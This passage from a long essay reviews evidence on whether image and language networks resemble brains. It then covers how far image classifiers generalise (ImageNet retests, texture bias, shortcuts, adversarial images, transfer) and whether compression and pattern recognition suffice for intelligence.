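Much more data supports the claim that networks predict brain activity. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, showed two macaques 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each while the monkeys kept their eyes fixed. The images showed animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, in many positions and sizes, against unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded activity at 128 sites in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, and 168 in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest stage of the pathway that handles object recognition.

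The researchers then tested thousands of small image networks on the same pictures. Networks that sorted the objects better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those selected for sorting well, although the selection used no brain data.

They then built a larger network, using objects that weren't in the test. It matched the accuracy obtainable from the IT recordings, and its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as any earlier model. (Explainable variation excludes random differences between showings of the same picture.) The layer below the top predicted V4 best, at 51.7%. A hypothetical model based only on each object's exact category predicted significantly less than the network in IT and almost nothing in V4. So the fit wasn't just a result of the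 brain and the network both sorting objects into the same eight groups.

In the same experiment, Yamins and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the recorded activity. With the IT recordings, a classifier labelled objects about as well as people did, even when the objects' size, position and angle varied a great deal. With the V4 recordings, it matched people only when these varied little. A simple weighted sum of IT activity is therefore enough to sort objects, much as the last layer of an image network sorts them using features from the hidden layers. But the researchers trained the classifiers, so we can't conclude that the monkey's brain uses IT activity in the same way.

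### What a linear map can show

In most studies of this kind, researchers fit a linear map that predicts the response at each recording site from a weighted sum of the network's units, rather than comparing units with neurons one to one. They choose the weights using some of the images, then test the predictions on images they held back.

A good fit is informative because a linear map can only compute weighted sums. For example, a site that fires when exactly one of two shapes is present computes exclusive-or. No weighted sum of the two inputs can predict its response, but a weighted sum of the two hidden units in the earlier exclusive-or network can. So when a linear map succeeds on new images, the network has already computed non-linear features that carry the needed information.

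The fit doesn't show how the brain computes them. A network that supplied only the size of the difference between the two inputs would predict this imaginary site just as well. The test also only predicts the brain from the network, not the network from the brain. If ten of a network's thousand units are enough to predict a site, the map can give the rest a weight of zero, and the score won't show that most of the network has no counterpart there.

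*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that networks with different designs predicted human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. It concluded that what the networks share, a series of non-linear filters that each cover a small patch of the image, seems to matter more than how they differ. This supports a claim about a broad family of systems but weakens any claim that one particular network is the right model.

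### Language models and language areas

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the same method to 43 language models. They used three sets of recordings: brain scans of people reading short passages, electrode recordings of people reading sentences word by word, and brain scans of people listening to five-minute stories. They included only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words.

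The best model, GPT2-xl, scored close to 100% on the two reading datasets and 32% on the stories. These scores are percentages of a ceiling, which estimates how well anything could predict such noisy data. The ceilings were low, with correlations of 0.32 for the passages and 0.17 for the electrode recordings, so even a perfect score would account for only about 10% of the raw variation in the passage data and 3% in the electrode data.

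Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44, while skill at other language tasks showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes instead that the models fit brain data because they discover useful features of language, whether or not the brain is predicting words.

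Untrained models with random weights also scored well above chance. They can't predict the next word or do anything else useful with language, so part of a brain score must come from something other than linguistic ability.

### The critique by Bowers and colleagues

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that prediction is the wrong test of whether two systems share a mechanism. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one but works quite differently. They say researchers should instead change one thing at a time, such as replacing photographs with line drawings, and check whether both systems respond the same way. On their reading of the psychological literature, image networks reproduce almost none of the findings about human vision.

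They back this up with an experiment in which a network learnt to classify photographs by a patch of pixels added to each one. On one common measure of whether two systems treat the same images as alike, this network matched monkey IT as closely as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The result held only when the patches for categories that IT treats as similar were placed close together. So the experiment shows that a network can score highly without processing images as the brain does, but not that ordinary networks get their scores this way.

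They also raise practical objections. The IT scores on Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks match brains and behaviour, rested on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Its two tests for the first stage of visual cortex agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.42), and one network ranked in the top ten on one test and outside the top 110 on the other. When other researchers ran new scans using both familiar and unfamiliar objects, the networks matched human brains much less closely, and for unfamiliar objects the researchers found no strong match at any layer.

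The journal printed replies alongside the article. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins, Schrimpf and colleagues (2023) complain that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives. They want models that take actual images as input and a shared set of tests that anyone can add to. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, treat networks as a language for stating hypotheses. If so, the failure of today's networks needn't count against later ones. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, largely agree with the critics about the facts, and report that the mismatch between network and human strategies is getting worse as networks grow.

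Bowers and colleagues replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) that they too expect deep networks to play an important part in modelling vision. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the original titles suggest, and is mostly about how to judge whether a network matches human vision. The critique makes a persuasive case that high scores can't establish a common mechanism. That would be a serious problem for anyone who infers a common mechanism from the scores, and then a common kind of intelligence. It is less of a problem for the scope view, which only needs brains and networks to share an ability, because two systems can both recognise chairs by different means.

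### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Later results are more mixed. Among the favourable ones, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that better-performing vision and language models generally fit brains better, with diminishing returns. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) examines how a model's layers line up with successive moments in the brain's response. The match improved with model size across eight models trained on the same amount of data, and with the amount of preceding text a model could read.

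But larger models also have more units, which gives a linear map more inputs to fit with. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study that corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. The advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed.

How researchers divide their data can matter just as much. Brain responses to neighbouring sentences resemble one another, so if the sentences are shuffled before being split into training and test sets, most test sentences have a close neighbour in the training set. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), GPT2-XL's middle layers did worst with shuffled sentences and best when the test sentences came in unbroken blocks. A model that contained no language, only information about which sentences were close together in the same passage, could account for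 much of the shuffled result. This is a good reason to distrust the older scores near 100%, though it doesn't make every language result an artefact.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that the best models predict activity in a person's visual cortex at least as well as another person's brain does in almost every area tested. One likely reason is that the other person's scan is noisy and the network's output isn't. Since no network is more like a human brain than another human brain is, a linear fit no longer measures likeness at this level. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) therefore breaks the score down. Using data from eight people who viewed the same photographs, it identifies the response patterns that can be predicted from one brain to another and checks which of them a network recovers. Networks with good overall accuracy can still get this profile wrong.

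Controlled experiments on the models themselves are closer to what Bowers and colleagues asked for. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to fit brain data worse, alongside comparison models that kept their fit. With GPT-2, the comparison model did better on language tasks overall, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and its higher win rates in syntax and semantics weren't significant after correction for multiple tests. If models needed to be brain-like to handle language well, one would expect a larger effect, although GPT-2 is a small, old model to test this on.

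*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) would reserve the word "alignment" for results that survive strict controls, reproduce the relations between one brain and another, and point to a specific mechanism. By that standard, a high prediction score alone is not enough to show alignment. The scores do support the weaker conclusion that training on pictures or text often produces features that can predict activity in the matching brain areas.

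### Memory, planning and action

Nearly all of this evidence comes from brains taking in information. The monkeys had to keep their eyes still while they were shown pictures, and Yamins and colleagues averaged the activity over a tenth of a second. The people in the language studies read or listened, and Schrimpf and colleagues found lower scores outside the language areas. No subject in these experiments had to recall a past event, plan a route or pick up a cup. Even the grid-cell model represents only an animal's location, and its simulated animal moves at random rather than choosing where to go.

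Several people in the debate over vision want to widen the tests. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, would keep deep learning but study it with tasks closer to what vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. Slagter (2023) argues that perception is active and guided from the top down, and that models which passively receive images leave this out. Researchers have also begun to look beyond perception. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compares 24 models with brain networks involved in creativity, but warns that with so few models a single one can sway the correlations.

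Some people with brain damage are severely impaired at identifying objects by sight but can still reach for and handle them. In 1992, the neuroscientists Goodale and Milner attributed this to two separate visual pathways, one for recognition and one for action. Guiding a hand may also be a kind of pattern recognition, but it differs from the kind impaired in these people and from the kind that Yamins and colleagues compared with a network.

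The lack of evidence about planning doesn't show that planning works differently, and whether planning is a form of pattern recognition is a separate question. Either way, the premise that brains recognise patterns still holds, because a brain can do that and other things as well. The scope view's premise that narrow and general systems differ mainly in scope is more doubtful. An ordinary image network could learn a label for every kind of object on Earth and still be unable to tell whether it had seen a particular photograph the day before, because that requires a memory, which more labels would not supply.

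## How wide an image classifier's ability is

On the scope view, a good image classifier is intelligent about "image classification". That name covers any picture anyone might want to label, but a classifier learns from one collection of pictures, and developers usually test it on others from the same collection. Its real scope could therefore be much narrower than the name. It could also be wider in another way, since the network's internal features may help with labels it never learnt.

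### Retesting ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet contains over a million photographs with 1,000 different labels, and for years researchers competed to raise their networks' accuracy on the same test photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether those networks would do as well on new, similar photographs. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, taking pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in about the same period. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given object. The researchers then drew ten pictures for each label, choosing them so that workers had selected the new pictures about as often as the old ones.

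Every network did worse on the new test. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one percentage point. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a simple formula predicts the new accuracy from the old:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A network that scored 80% on the old test would score about 69% on the new one.

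Recht and colleagues thought accuracy more likely fell because the new pictures were a little harder than because researchers, through repeated use of the old test, had tuned their networks to its particular pictures. If tuning were the cause, the later networks, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same candidates.

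| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The pictures that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets and took all the pictures from the same website, but the classifiers' average accuracy still varied by 14 points depending on how readily workers had picked out the objects. People may not have the same trouble. In a parallel retest with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with ten labels, networks lost 3 to 15 points, but people's accuracy hardly changed, even on the new pictures that networks most often got wrong. The test with people was only a first check, and Recht and colleagues didn't repeat it for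 ImageNet.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although a photograph of a desk might show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compares 315 networks on the old and new tests. With one right answer per picture, the networks lost roughly 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as right, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one. A measure designed for pictures with several valid labels put the losses at 0 to 6 points. This is good reason to think the original figures overstated the problem, but all but four networks still lost at least a point on the last measure.

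*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that newer networks' confidence also matches their accuracy more closely than older networks' does on the new ImageNet test, which makes low confidence a better sign of a mistake. Confident mistakes remain a problem, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tests a method for catching them when pictures are corrupted, drawn or otherwise unlike the training photographs. Recht's retest was much easier than classifying such pictures. It required only what Chollet calls local generalisation, the handling of new cases of a known task.

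### Texture and shape

A classifier can also reach the right label in an unexpected way. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

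The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. Three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and outlines, although the researchers made these from photographs that every network had labelled correctly.

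A network needs to learn little about overall shape to do well on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and could not use their relative positions, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the test photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time, so the preference for texture was not a fixed property of the design.

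Researchers still disagree about how much ordinary classifiers depend on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticize the mixed pictures for spreading the texture over the background as well as the object, and the test for having people answer by clicking on icons shaped like the objects. Preferring one clue when two conflict is also different from needing it, so they removed one kind of information at a time. They cut each picture into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape, and smoothed fine detail while keeping most edges to reduce texture. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each viewer kept.

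| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, came closest to people.

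However, shuffling might destroy more information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by using hand-designed features and PCA to measure how much each change reduced the differences between categories. They then compared blurring with warping at similar levels of damage. All five networks of the older convolutional type, which includes ResNet-50, kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping, which again suggests that they depend more on texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) questions whether the original mixed pictures validly separate shape from texture. The answer evidently depends on how researchers remove each clue, but both suppression studies found that some newer networks cope with the changes better than older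 ones.

### Shortcuts

Texture is at least part of the object, but a network can also learn a shortcut, a clue that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays with their own mark printed in the corner. If 90% of the patients at the first hospital are ill and 10% at the second, the rule "ill if the first hospital's mark is present" is right for 90% of the X-rays without using the lungs. It would also be right for about 90% of new X-rays from the same hospitals, but at a third hospital with a different mark, it would label every patient healthy.

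A classifier can rely on backgrounds in the same way. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show grass, grass predicts "cow", and the classifier may mislabel a cow on a beach. The network described earlier that classified photographs by an added patch of pixels shows that networks learn such rules when the data allow it.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that misleading correlations like these are much harder for networks than other changes in the data, even when several other changes occur together. In the experiments, 1% of the training examples went against the correlation, as a photograph of a cow on a beach would. Prior training on ImageNet raised the score of ResNet18, a small network, from 62.4 to 81.5 on datasets whose changes the researchers controlled, but only from 53.9 to 61.6 on real-world datasets. Large general-purpose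 networks showed a similar weakness on real-world data. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) reports that its method for finding and removing shortcuts in networks that have already been trained improved accuracy on unusual photographs.

Shortcuts are a more serious problem for the scope view than a drop in accuracy is. The hospital rule is a skill at reading marks, and calling it "diagnosis", even poor diagnosis within a narrow scope, would credit it with a task it doesn't do.

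### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a network mislabel it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a quick way to make them. The method calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction.

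A linear classifier shows why this works. If an image has n pixels, the average size of a weight is m and each pixel moves by ε, the score can change by

ε × m × n

With 65,536 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, the score changes by about 4.6. That could raise it from −2 to 2.6, and the probability of "dog" from 12% to 93%. If the same steps went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically change by about 0.02.

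Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. The changes in these tests were large enough to see, but people can still read such digits easily. Training the network on altered images as well as ordinary ones reduced its 89.4% error rate to 17.9%.

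"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" says that earlier findings, in which small changes to an image made a classifier mislabel it, suggest that classifiers don't learn the true concepts behind the labels. It compares what they learn to a "Potemkin village", a front that looks convincing for ordinary pictures but has nothing behind it. The paper is less dismissive than that phrase sounds. It presents the flaw as something to fix, and points out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can at least represent a function that resists small changes.

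Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed another explanation. Photographs may contain patterns that really predict the label but that people don't notice. Training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, including these. A small alteration to a picture of a dog can then add the faint pattern that usually accompanies cats.

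To test this, they altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary trained network gave it a different label, and then relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learnt nothing useful about cats.

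| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one new label for each old label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the new network reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 10%. If every dog were labelled "cat" in training, a network that relied on what people can see would label real dogs as cats. The new network must therefore have learnt from patterns in the alterations that also occur in ordinary photographs.

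Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial images have a different cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates images that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are less alien than they seem, because they belong to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical, arguing that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose features from them alone.

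Goodfellow's and Ilyas's readings are closer than they first appear. A faint pattern can reliably indicate dogs in a collection of photographs without having anything to do with what makes an animal a dog. Ilyas's experiment shows that the network has learnt something true about the photographs, so its accuracy has a real basis. But the network may still lack the concept that people associate with the label.

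Chilson and Schwitzgebel use Ilyas's result to defend the classifier's intelligence. They argue that if a system achieves its goals by unfamiliar means, we should expect it to fail in unfamiliar places. People also make absurd mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

The comparison with illusions answers anyone who would dismiss a system because of one strange error, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, but it is a weaker reason to think the errors don't matter. People have to design illusions with some care, whereas a short calculation was enough to make a classifier misread most of the digit images, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that people seem immune to such alterations under normal viewing conditions. An illusion also leaves most of a person's vision intact, which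 we know because we have tested people's vision in so many other ways. To judge a classifier's mistakes, we likewise have to find out how often they happen and in which conditions.

### Using the features for other tasks

Beginners in machine learning often start by taking an ImageNet network and adapting it to new labels. This is the usual reply to the common claim that a network trained for one task is useless for others. Defenders of that claim can answer that the adapted network is a different network, since somebody had to retrain at least its last layer.

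A trained ImageNet classifier has a narrow range of outputs, but the features it computes may be useful more widely. It can only give its 1,000 labels, so it can't name a dish that isn't among them. But its earlier layers may already compute features that distinguish that dish from others, in which case training a new linear classifier on those features will be enough to recognize it.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this with 16 networks and 12 picture collections other than ImageNet, including food, birds, flowers, textures and indoor and outdoor scenes. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on the new collections, with a correlation of 0.99. When they let all the weights change, the correlation was 0.96, and accuracy was higher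 than with fixed features in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and collection.

ImageNet accuracy did not always predict so well how useful a network's features would be for other image collections. Some common training settings changed accuracy by less than one point but made the features much worse for those collections. This drop was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on their own task can therefore differ greatly in how useful their features are for other tasks.

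The features also helped less with fine distinctions. One network identified car models with 92.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 93.3% when first trained on ImageNet. For aircraft, the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. The learner could handle both tasks without the ImageNet features, so its scope was wider than theirs. Burgert and colleagues found similar flexibility when they trained ResNet-50 from scratch in other fields. It came to depend more on colour in medical images and more on texture in satellite and aerial images.

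A user can give CLIP a new set of labels just by writing them down, without training a new last layer, because CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same feature space and picks the phrase closest to the picture. Its scope is therefore much wider than an ordinary classifier's, but it still depends on the condition of the pictures. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a frosted-glass effect reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. Adding frost to photographs of food reduced the accuracy of DINOv2, another general-purpose vision network, by 3.3%, even with a last layer trained for food.

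### One task name, two scopes

Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with repainted photographs shows how little we can infer about a network's ability from the name "image classifier". They trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and another on the repainted ones, then tested each on both kinds. The table shows how often the right label was among each network's top five guesses.

| Training pictures | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
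|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Repainted | 82.6% | 79.0% |

Both networks have the same design and the same 1,000 labels, and both do "image classification", but which one succeeds depends on the standard. Only the first reaches 90% on ordinary photographs, and only the second reaches 75% on both kinds. To choose one for a book of illustrations, somebody has to test them on illustrations, because the name of the task doesn't distinguish them.

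## Whether recognising patterns is enough for intelligence

Tests can show how widely a classifier succeeds at recognising patterns, but not whether that success amounts to intelligence. To conclude that it does, the scope view also needs the claims that intelligence consists in recognising patterns well enough to handle new cases, and that a small amount of this ability still counts as intelligence.

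Stephen Downes, who defines intelligence as the capacity to recognise, thinks that all human intelligence is based on pattern recognition. He says it would take a very good argument to change his mind, especially after seeing what GPT-4 could do with less computing power and data than a person has. Other writers base intelligence on prediction instead. Replying to a post about Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence*, Downes called recognition and prediction the same phenomenon seen from different perspectives. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes that nobody expected a next-word predictor to become "a real AI", but that this seemingly happened in 2021. According to Poggio Lab's summary, the book treats intelligence as prediction and traces it continuously from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI.

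Prediction is a broader task than sorting things into categories. For example, a system has to multiply to reliably predict what follows "347 × 29 =". If anything that improves prediction counts as recognising patterns, the claim that recognising patterns is enough for intelligence becomes more plausible, but mostly because the term then covers multiplication and whatever else a predictor might need.

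### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Compressing data means storing it in fewer bits in a way that lets someone recover it. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Suppose it rains on three days out of four in some town, and a simple predictor gives rain a probability of 0.75 every day. To store "rain, rain, dry", the method starts with all the numbers from 0 to 1 and keeps narrowing the range:

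- Rain on the first day keeps the lowest three quarters, from 0 to 0.75.
- Rain on the second day keeps the lowest three quarters of that, from 0 to 0.5625.
- A dry third day keeps the top quarter of what remains, from 0.4219 to 0.5625.

The final range has a width of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1406. The stored code is a string of binary digits that picks out a spot inside the range, here 1000, which stands for the numbers from 0.5 to 0.5625. Good predictions leave a wide range, and it takes fewer digits to point to a wide range than to a narrow one. In general,

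bits needed ≤ −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + 2

where each p is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Four bits for three days is worse than writing one digit a day, but the extra 2 bits don't grow with the data. A thousand days with 750 rainy ones need at most about 813 bits instead of 1,000. A better predictor that gave a probability of 0.95 to each day's actual weather would need only about 76.

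The decoder needs the same predictor to divide the range in the same places. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that standard LLM training minimises this same sum of logarithms, so learning to predict text is also learning to compress it.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved that an efficient compressor yields an equally good predictor if its codes sort in the same order as the originals. Without that condition, the result fails if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers assume. For example, suppose each file contains a million random-looking digits followed by the short key that generated them. A compressor can store only the key, but a predictor that reads from the beginning can't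 predict the digits because the key comes last.

### Compressing pictures with a language model

Delétang and colleagues tested how well Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter LLM trained mainly on text, could compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, speech from audiobooks, and random data. They kept its weights fixed and gave it 2,048 bytes at a time. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

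| Compressor | Text | Pictures | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| PNG (made for pictures) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Chinchilla, counting its own size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 | 14,101 |

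Chinchilla beat the programs that engineers had designed for pictures and sound. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model picks up regularities from the earlier part of each piece. They think it is unlikely, though possible, that its training text included some pictures or sound encoded as characters. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better figures than its table does, 43.4% for pictures and 16.4% for speech.

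The small transformer is a narrow predictor. It compressed text well but more than doubled the size of the pictures, because it gave low probabilities to the bytes that came next. It did worse on pictures than a predictor that treated every byte as equally likely.

The last row counts the model as part of the message, since the receiver needs a copy. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which is a lot to send to save half a gigabyte. Its size would matter less if people used the same model to compress far more data. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained much smaller models, of at most about 40 megabytes, on 165 gigabytes of text, pictures, sound or mixtures of them. Even counting their own size, these models beat standard compression programs on the kinds of data they had trained on. The best reduced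 sound to 49% of its size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But they couldn't beat the standard programs on kinds of data missing from their training. Models trained on a mixture could compress more kinds of data, though each slightly less well, so these small models became broader by training on more kinds of data and hardly at all by transfer.

Whether better compression goes with more intelligence depends on the systems compared. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits per character 31 LLMs needed to compress recent text, and found a correlation of about −0.95 with the models' average scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation is negative because fewer bits mean better compression. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) at first found no clear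 relationship for newer coding models on the same coding tests. After they used a wider set of tests and gave every model a little extra training to answer in the right format, they found a logarithmic rather than linear relationship.

Both studies compared LLMs only with other LLMs and measured intelligence by test scores. gzip compresses text to a third of its size but can't answer a question about it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of LLMs, describes the prevailing view as holding that effective compression "can give rise to" intelligence, which is more cautious than the slogan that compression is intelligence.

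The best evidence for a closer link comes from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025). Liao and Gu gave an untrained network of 76,000 parameters one ARC-AGI puzzle at a time. For about 20 minutes, the network searched for a short description of the grids it could see, with no constraint on the missing grid. The version of the missing grid that came out with the shortest description became the answer, and it was right for 20% of the evaluation puzzles. An ordinary network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75%. Compression contributed to this result, but so did the network's design, which treats colours, rotations and reflections as interchangeable. That is a large part of what someone needs to know about these puzzles.

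### Association and cause

The computer scientist Judea Pearl objects that deep learning finds only associations. In an interview quoted in AI Singapore's *AI and Curve Fitting*, he called its achievements curve fitting, "albeit complex and nontrivial". He was still impressed by how many practical problems it could solve. The article illustrates curve fitting with a line that separates healthy from diseased specimens by measurements of two genes.

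One gene is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a study of 100 people gives these results:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| High gene activity | 40 | 10 |
| Low gene activity | 10 | 40 |

The rule "ill if activity is high" is right for 80% of the people in the table. Suppose a drug lowers everybody's gene activity. If high activity causes the illness and nothing else links the two, the share of people who are ill should fall from 50% to 20%. If the illness causes the high activity, the drug will cure nobody. The table fits both explanations equally well, and so would a table of a million people, so a doctor could know the pattern perfectly and still not know whether to prescribe the drug.

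A defender of pattern recognition can reply that data can also come from experiments. If doctors gave the drug to a random half of the patients, an ordinary fitted curve would estimate its effect, and an LLM can read the reports of thousands of such trials. Pearl's supporters can answer that nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether doctors chose the patients at random. Somebody has to know that, or the system has to run the trial itself. The objection is therefore mainly about where the data came from and what the system knows about that, and it applies fully to a classifier trained on a fixed collection of labelled cases.

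This limit on what such a classifier can do is compatible with the scope view. The view's first premise is harder to defend, because a person who understands the illness can say what the drug would do. Downes might call that recognising a causal pattern, but the gene classifier doesn't recognise patterns in that sense.

### Goals and action

Most of the definitions that support the scope view mention goals, and a prediction alone doesn't determine what to do. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% and carrying an umbrella causes one unit of annoyance. If getting wet would cause five units, the expected annoyance of going without is 1.5, so it is better to take the umbrella. If getting wet would cause only two, the expected annoyance is 0.6, and it is better to leave the umbrella at home, even though the forecast is the same.

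Marcus Hutter, who funds a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, doesn't think compression is sufficient either. The prize's website describes compressing well as "closely related to acting intelligently" (Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*), but Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* lists two key concepts in intelligence, compression and utility maximisation (choosing whatever best serves one's goals).

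Someone who thinks recognising patterns is enough can reply that labelling already fits Legg and Hutter's framework of actions and rewards. *Universal Intelligence* also lists classification systems and prediction algorithms among the things whose intelligence a good definition should measure. The umbrella example supports this view as well. The decision takes one multiplication and one comparison, whereas the forecast takes a weather service, so nearly all the difficulty is in predicting.

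But the goal of labelling correctly belongs to the people who built the classifier. If a thumb covers half the lens, the classifier still labels the picture, which now shows a thumb and half a dog. A person trying to identify the animal would ask the photographer to move the thumb. The classifier cannot change its input or detect that the input needs changing. A system whose actions affect its next input has to plan, and one multiplication is not enough for that.

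### Planning

You have a three-litre jug, a five-litre jug and a tap, and you need exactly four litres. One solution is to fill the larger jug and pour from it until the smaller is full, which leaves two litres in the larger. You then empty the smaller jug, pour the two litres into it and refill the larger. The smaller jug now has room for one more litre, so topping it up from the larger leaves four litres in the larger jug.

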